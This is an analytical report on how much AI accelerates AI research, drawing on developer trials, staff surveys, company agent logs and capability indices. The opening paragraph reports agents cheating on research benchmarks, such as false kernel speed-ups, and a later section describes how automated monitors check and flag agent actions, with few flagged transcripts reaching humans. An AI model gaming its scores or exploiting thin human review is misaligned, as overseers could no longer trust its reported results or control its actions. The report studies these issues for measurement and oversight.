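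Hidden scores only partly protect against cheating. Weco's first version produced many false speed-ups on kernel tasks, and Datawhale reports that cheating became less common over the run but did not disappear. An independent target can also help an agent that isn't cheating. A-EVO-Lab describes an automated post-training project in which new candidates kept setting records on the development score while results on the external target did not change. The system detected this and began looking for changes that improved the external results, even if the development score fell. Researchers routinely make this kind of adjustment, but the system could do so only because people had given it a second measure.

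### Completing a task and choosing one

In all of these tests, somebody has already decided what is worth doing. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to check, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is, deal with other people and adjust the goal along the way. They may also disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. Benchmark tasks also suit training with verifiable rewards, so models may improve faster on them than on the rest of a researcher's work.

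Some evidence suggests that agents choose safe changes when they can. Datawhale reports that most agents in AI4AI-Bench, another test of AI research, did not change the core learning algorithm. That is a sensible way to improve a score in a few hours. But the largest algorithmic gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues came from the switch to the Transformer, which is the kind of change these agents avoided.

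OpenAI's description of how Sol post-trained Luna shows how easily a completed task can look like independent research. A researcher gave Sol a loosely worded prompt, and Sol found the training settings, picked the chips, started the run and checked that it was working. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* later added a clarification from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, that most of the recipe already existed from Sol's own training and Sol had adapted it to a smaller model. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two senior researchers perhaps two more weeks. Sol therefore saved considerable time, but people had worked out the method and decided to use it.

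A direct test of how well agents choose research projects would give agents and human researchers the same computing budget, let each group pick its own projects, and compare how much the results improved a large model. This would be slow and expensive, since it might take months to find out whether each choice was good, and with only a handful of projects, luck would strongly affect the comparison. Testers could shorten it by asking agents to rank proposals whose results a company knows but has never published. That would measure how well an agent recognises good ideas, but not whether it could have come up with them.

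## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers

An AI agent that scores well when working alone may save a researcher little time, because someone still has to explain the task, wait for the result and check it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with software developers to measure the time saved.

### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task, so the two groups of tasks should have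 been about equally hard.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they were free to use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues compared the times:

Change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119, an uplift of 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, an uplift of 1.25. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

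Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped. In one, developers finished 56% faster, but they were writing a very basic web server, which probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. Others counted lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can increase both without getting more work done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it.

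The researchers found evidence that five of 21 possible causes contributed to the slowdown, many of them specific to this setting. The developers knew their code very well, their projects had strict standards for new contributions, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The result is therefore a poor guide to programming in general, and the models tested are now long out of date. The more relevant finding today is that the developers misjudged AI's effect on work they had just done by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

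### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

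Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

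Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the others, which reduces the total from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 38%. If the developer withholds four of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 24 hours by hand and 21 with AI, so the trial would measure a saving of only about 13%.

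The refusals were also partly due to pay, which METR had cut from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models, unlike those of early 2025, cause "material acceleration". This is probably right, given the direction of the bias, but METR's fuller account describes the data as only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

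### A trial with AI on both sides

A study can avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

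Participants had no reason to avoid the trial for fear of losing AI, and they could not choose which tasks to submit. The task is also real AI research work, unlike most tasks in the earlier trials. But the 1.8 figure measures only what the newer model added to the older one, so the uplift over working without AI is unknown. Whether a script runs faster can also be checked quickly and reliably, which favours AI.

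### Asking people instead

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about speed and value, which can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

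The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents were also asked, in three differently worded questions, how much AI multiplied the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. They estimated that this multiple had been 1.3 in March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5 by March 2027.

METR saw several reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in the earlier trial. METR also looked into seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public results it could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

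AI companies have surveyed their own staff with less care. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because, METR explains, the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options, the framing of the questions and Anthropic's decision to count one missing answer as a "no". It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

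In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The larger sample addresses one of METR's criticisms. The question also covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the dashboards they built only because they had AI. But it asked people to imagine working without tools they used every day, and the developers in METR's trial got a similar comparison wrong even though they had just worked both with and without AI.

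### How a fourfold gain shrinks

Even a correct answer that AI makes a researcher four times as fast can mean several things. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in value. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of an eight-hour day coding and the other half on other work, such as meetings and reading results. AI then makes coding four times as fast and doesn't affect the rest.

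| What is compared | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The old day's work | 8 hours / (1 + 4) hours | 1.6 |
| The new day's work, still with four hours of coding | (16 + 4) hours / 8 hours | 2.5 |
| The value of the new day's work | (4 + 4 + 6) / 8 | 1.75 |

In the second row, the researcher uses the time saved to write more code, producing a day's work that would have taken 20 hours without AI. The third row is the same, except that the additional 12 hours' worth of code is half as valuable per hour as the original four hours' worth, perhaps because the most useful programs came first. All three overall speedups are far below the fourfold speedup in coding, and Amdahl's law limits the first to a factor of two however fast coding becomes.

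The example in the second row comes from an analysis by METR (2026) of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session, and METR divided that by the time the person spent. Time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. The person with the largest saving usually ran more than two agents at once.

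METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true uplift, because people use agents where they expect them to help and some of the work would not have been worth doing by hand. In a small sample from one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. The language model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check them against.

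Anthropic's figures on code, which show its engineers merging about eight times as much per day as before AI, allow a different calculation. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a standard economic formula:

Uplift = M^b

The estimated uplift in research productivity is M^b, where M is the factor by which code output grows and b is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If b is one half, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, and each doubling of code raises productivity by only about 41%. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

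The formula assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's original trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become equally wordy, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. Anthropic's staff may also be writing code because it has become easy or fun. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who made a tool they would not have written by hand, which draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

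Under a stricter view of bottlenecks, every unit of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Researchers who once spent half their time coding could then at most double their code, even if AI wrote it instantly. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the extra code can partly replace other work or that much of it contributes little to research, and line counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

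### If the fourfold figure were true

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, takes the strongest reading of the Anthropic poll and considers what would follow. On this reading, a fourfold gain means that keeping its AI would be as good for Anthropic's productivity as giving it up and having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. This is a much stronger claim than saying that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It also means more than having four times as many employees, because a larger team would have to divide up and coordinate its work.

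Greenblatt doubted that AI had achieved this. His low-confidence guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he believed that well-informed people at Anthropic had estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4. These estimates are also weak evidence, but they show how much informed people can disagree about the same model.

He then estimated how much faster AI itself would progress. Research speed depends on both labour and experiment compute, and about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect:

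Research speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Overall speed-up = 2/3 × research speed-up + 1/3

Labour and compute are each measured relative to their level without the speed-up. If compute stays the same, its term is 1.

| Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of research | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 2.14 | 1.76 |
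| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

By this calculation, a true fourfold uplift would bring Anthropic fairly close to doubling overall progress, which it treats as a dramatic acceleration. But Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Greenblatt found this hard to believe if Anthropic was using "uplift" as he had defined it, and asked the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders check it.

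The exponents are his judgement. He considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute making up the rest, and these would change the result for a fourfold uplift to 1.34 or 2.09. So the calculation can't show whether Anthropic was near its threshold. It does show why a careless survey is a problem, since a speed-up of 1.55 is modest and one of 4 is very large.

Greenblatt said that if he learned the fourfold figure was true, his median forecast for a milestone he calls "Automated Coder" would shorten from four years away to about 1.3 years. Most of the change would come from realising that AI was already more capable than he had thought, rather than from the faster progress itself.

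### More code, but fewer finished products

At ordinary software companies, AI can increase coding activity more than it increases the output of finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software than developers who didn't. More apps appeared in the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

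Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes, task records and calendar entries, at 718 companies. The companies adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just started using it with those that had not. Coding productivity rose more than software output, and human code review seems to be part of the reason. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

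AI companies may have less trouble with this, because their staff know the tools well and can use AI to review code. But running more experiments speeds up their progress only if the experiments lead to better models or cheaper training. If researchers already test their ten best ideas, another 90 experiments will probably teach them less per experiment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked at the models themselves and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

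### What researchers expected to hold them back

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, held in March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Interviewers asked them to imagine that AI copies of a company's staff gave it 900 times as much labour, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. In this scenario, the company had enough extra chips to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate. The researchers first considered a real project of their own that had lasted at least a month, then estimated the effect on the whole field.

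The interviewed researchers expected AI to speed up the design and coding of experiments, theoretical work and the analysis of results. They expected small experiments to gain the most, because writing the code takes most of the effort. Large runs would gain less, since teams usually find the bugs at small scale first and the chips determine how long a run takes. One researcher said that a shortage of computing power was already delaying experiments. Fine-tuning was a partial exception because it uses little compute, and one interviewee thought it was limited instead by a shortage of talent.

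The researchers disagreed about how much better AI could get at choosing experiments. One argued that many people are already good at it, and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another thought that a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, so AI might gain a lot by picking more of those. AI could also run many small experiments in place of a few large ones, but some methods work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of human feedback, which might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. In robotics and other fields that need data from the physical world, collecting the data could remain slow however many AI researchers there were.

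Overall, the five interviewees estimated that 900 times the labour would speed up progress by only 2 to 20 times, the range that Davidson and Houlden drew on. They came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who already expected fairly quick progress. They were also guessing about a situation that nobody had experienced. Their reasons are more useful than their numbers, because a company can check the reasons by recording how much of a project's time its researchers spend writing code, waiting for chips and deciding what to try next.

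## Company records of research work done by AI

AI companies' own systems record what their agents do, so the companies don't have to rely on their researchers' impressions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of these records, including how long agents run, how much code they write and how often they finish a task. The figures come from real research work, much of it on models that outsiders can't yet test, but activity is much easier to count than progress.

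### Agent time at OpenAI

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that by mid-August the median researcher used them every day and consumed more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay. For the tenth of researchers who used the most, the figure was above $7,000. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400. These amounts show how quickly use has grown, but they don't measure OpenAI's own costs or the value of the work.

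The September report's most widely repeated figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running and counted every eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, including time from agents that other agents launched. Four agents running at once for 6.2 hours each would produce the same total. Before June, agents' total running time was below people's working time.

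Running time is a poor measure of work done. Three hours an agent spends on a dead end add as much to the total as three hours spent fixing a serious bug. The figure would also fall if OpenAI switched to a model that did the same work in half the time.

### What the agents do all day

To find out what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities, which covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

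This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. However, the analysis counts tokens, and important decisions can be short. A 300-token recommendation to abandon a project may matter more than a 30,000-token program, yet it accounts for only 1% of their combined tokens. The small share indicates that agents write few plans, but it doesn't measure the influence of those plans.

Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody was trying to improve these numbers, so they are fairly good evidence that agents now solve problems that researchers used to need a colleague for. They don't measure how much time this saves.

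The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose during 2026, and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Agents may have helped by writing the code and fixing failed runs, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the same period. If a company doubles its chips and its researchers run twice as many experiments of the same size, the extra chips alone could explain the increase.

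August also shows that the count is a poor measure of work on the strongest models. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, and the total barely changed. A researcher could therefore run a record number of experiments in a month when work on the most advanced model slowed down.

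### Tasks finished without help

OpenAI has also tried to measure whether agents succeed at what researchers ask of them. An AI classifier reads the record of each task, judges the outcome and estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

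The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the result considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 40 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 67% (40 of 60), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. An AI judge may also accept work that looks finished but contains a mistake, especially if the researcher discovers the mistake only days later.

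In October, according to the November report, agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026) but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

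AI-written kernels for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip had beaten those of human experts, but they covered only selected parts of one model. The November success rate of 25% on inference code also counts failures, so it is a better guide to what happens when a researcher gives AI an ordinary piece of this work.

Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved. Take a three-hour task that needs half an hour of a researcher's time to explain and check, and assume that a failed attempt is worthless:

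Time saved = success rate × 3 hours − 0.5 hours

If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, delegation saves the researcher about 11 minutes per task on average. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes, an uplift of about 1.4 on such tasks. With half an hour of overhead, delegation saves time only if the agent succeeds more than one time in six. In practice, failed attempts are often partly useful, which raises the savings, but others mislead the researcher and waste time.

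The rise from 23% to 46% could also reflect a change in what researchers delegate. If they gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks, with success rates of 79% and 25%, the overall rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 65.5%, even if the agents had not improved. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew noticeably between January and August. But researchers also began delegating more high-level work, which probably pulled the average down. Restricting the comparison to two-to-four-hour tasks reduces this problem, but tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

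In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks without help. This is consistent with the definition, which doesn't require the system to work independently or reach a particular success rate.

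### Anthropic's code

Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic put the share at more than 80%. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is a conservative estimate because the tracking system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include code generated by ordinary software.

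Anthropic's output of code per person had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Put together, the two figures have an odd implication. If Claude wrote 80% of the code, the amount not credited to it was:

0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times a typical engineer's entire output in 2024

Engineers are unlikely to be typing 60% more code than before they had agents, and one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Some of the increase probably comes from generated files and gaps in the tracking. The 1.6 figure is an upper estimate because Claude's share was above 80%, but it suggests that code volume can grow for reasons mostly unrelated to research.

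Some of the extra code is probably also worth little. Kwa suggests that low-stakes code, which AI may make more than 20 times faster to write, could be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. If two of the eight units an engineer now merges are as valuable as before and the other six are worth 10% as much, the total value is 2.6 units. Similarly, Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

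Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in the company's software interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Users benefited, but Anthropic would not otherwise have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, so the example doesn't show that the company gained four years of research.

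Code quality seems to have improved along with quantity. Many, but not all, Anthropic employees thought that Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. Even so, Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

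Anthropic uses another AI judge to measure how often Claude's sessions succeed, meaning that Claude clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction. For the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer does not know what the answer looks like, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such session, Claude took about two hours to find an obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days. The rise in the success rate is probably too large to be entirely an artefact. But the judge and the worker are both versions of Claude and may overlook the same errors, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can shift the rates over short periods.

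### How Anthropic measured the 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "AI leads", a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work.

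Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at this level rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A Chinese news report by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, instead starts from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least "AI collaborates", a lower level on the scale, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the number:

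1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels.

Starting from the company's records has the advantage of including work that never produces code. Using Claude to grade its own share of the work is an obvious weakness. The records are also likely to be more complete for agents than for people, because an agent logs everything it does, while two researchers who decide a project's direction over lunch may leave no record for Claude to find.

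The share of work that Claude leads can also jump when Claude's contribution grows only slightly. If Claude counted as leading a task once it did half of the work, and its contribution to a quarter of all tasks grew from 45% to 55%, the share it leads would rise from zero to 25%. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much research. It would help to know how the share of work at each level changed.

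A task list drawn from July would also probably include tasks that researchers took on because agents made them easy, like the 800 fixes. Such tasks increase the AI-led share without freeing anybody from the work they did before. The result also depends on how the categories are weighted. The relative weight of a hundred routine checks and one decision to redesign a model varies greatly depending on whether they are measured by number of tasks, working hours or estimated effect on the final model.

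If the 26% did correspond to working hours, and those tasks no longer took any human time, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, with everything else unchanged. Any larger gain would have to come from tasks that Claude and people share. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. A speedup of less than two is far below the eightfold growth in code, and below the fourfold gain in output that its research staff had estimated in March.

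"High-level supervision" can mean that a person set the goal and looked at the result, while other AI systems monitored the steps in between. 杨 reports that about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at once in August, so people can't have watched most of what they did. Software checks agents' actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000. According to IT之家, another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those go to people.

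### Google and comparisons between companies

According to a METR report of May 2026, which Chan and colleagues cite, Google said that AI played a part in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This description contains no numbers. Google's published figures for AlphaEvolve, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, measure the effect of particular improvements, not the share of Google's research that AI does.

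On how widely they use AI, the three companies' statements are similar enough to compare. OpenAI reported in the same METR document that practically all parts of the company used AI assistance, and Anthropic found at least some collaboration in more than 90% of its measured work. OpenAI and Anthropic also agree that people still direct the research. The more precise figures measure different things:

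| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Why the figures differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of agent work | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | About 30,000 agents at once | Running time relative to staff, against a number of agents |
| Success without help | 46% in October | 76% in May | Tasks of two to four human hours, against the most open-ended sessions |
| Role of AI in research | Planning is a minimal share of output | AI leads 26% of the work | Type of activity, against degree of automation |

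Each company used its own judge on its own staff's requests, and an open-ended task can be short, so the second row does not show that Claude was the better researcher. A fair comparison would need both companies' agents to attempt the same sample of tasks, with the same rules for what counts as help.

### Who publishes the numbers

Both companies sell the agents whose usefulness they are measuring, so they have a reason to publish the measures that rise fastest. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about its business, while arguing that better models make more kinds of work worth paying for. METR (2026) considers reports of AI's research contributions biased towards successes.

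However, the companies' motives are mixed. OpenAI published the 25% success rate on inference code and the high rate of human intervention, neither of which helps to sell an autonomous researcher. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's September report appeared, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Large figures can be used to argue for those measures as well as to sell products.

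Competition also gives the companies a reason to withhold the most useful data. To estimate whether research itself has sped up, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running agents. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which would let them check the grading and the choice of tasks. But the public may still not see the evidence. Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of what METR had found most informative.

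## Capability trends and whether AI progress has become faster

If AI has sped up AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. Researchers test this by plotting models' ability against time and checking whether the line has become steeper, which requires a measure of ability that works for both old and new models. Records of agents' running time and merged code can't show whether improvement has sped up.

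### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because nearly every model fails at first and nearly every new model passes a few years later. Epoch AI explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* says that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. A program estimates both at once by looking for the values that best reproduce the actual scores.

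Epoch can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took C and D. If a third model took B and C, its results show how much harder C is than B, which lets Epoch compare the old model's score on B with the new model's score on C.

The method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

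P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how strongly success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73%. A model four units ahead succeeds 98% of the time, and another unit raises this only to 99.3%. Near the top of a benchmark, a real improvement therefore barely changes the score, and a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated ability.

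Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has an ECI of about 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has about 150. Anthropic uses its own version, AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The links between the internal and public results are sparse, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

One objection to every index of this kind is that its units may not be equal. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has such a scale for AI. A rise from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 160 to 170. If the units shrink towards the top, steady progress will look like acceleration. A change of slope is therefore more convincing if it appears on several different measures.

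### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon uses more familiar units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating their success to the human time. It can be written as:

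P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks. These hours are the person's time, and the agent might finish in a few minutes.

The evidence is weakest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

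The estimates for the best models are therefore very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 12.2 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon may have more than doubled, but the intervals overlap so much that the true increase could be far smaller or larger. Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

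### From seven months to four

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. The figure now often given is four months. Both come from METR's data, but they cover different periods and use different sets of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (the oldest models keep their old estimates) |
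| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, 6.9-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 165 days, and switching to the new tasks shortens it further to 131. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

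On both sets of tasks, growth is faster when measured from a later starting date. This is better evidence of a real change than the headline figures, although METR gives no confidence intervals for the period from 2024. But much of the change came before AI gave researchers much measurable help. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly increasing compute for reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute and can't keep growing as fast.

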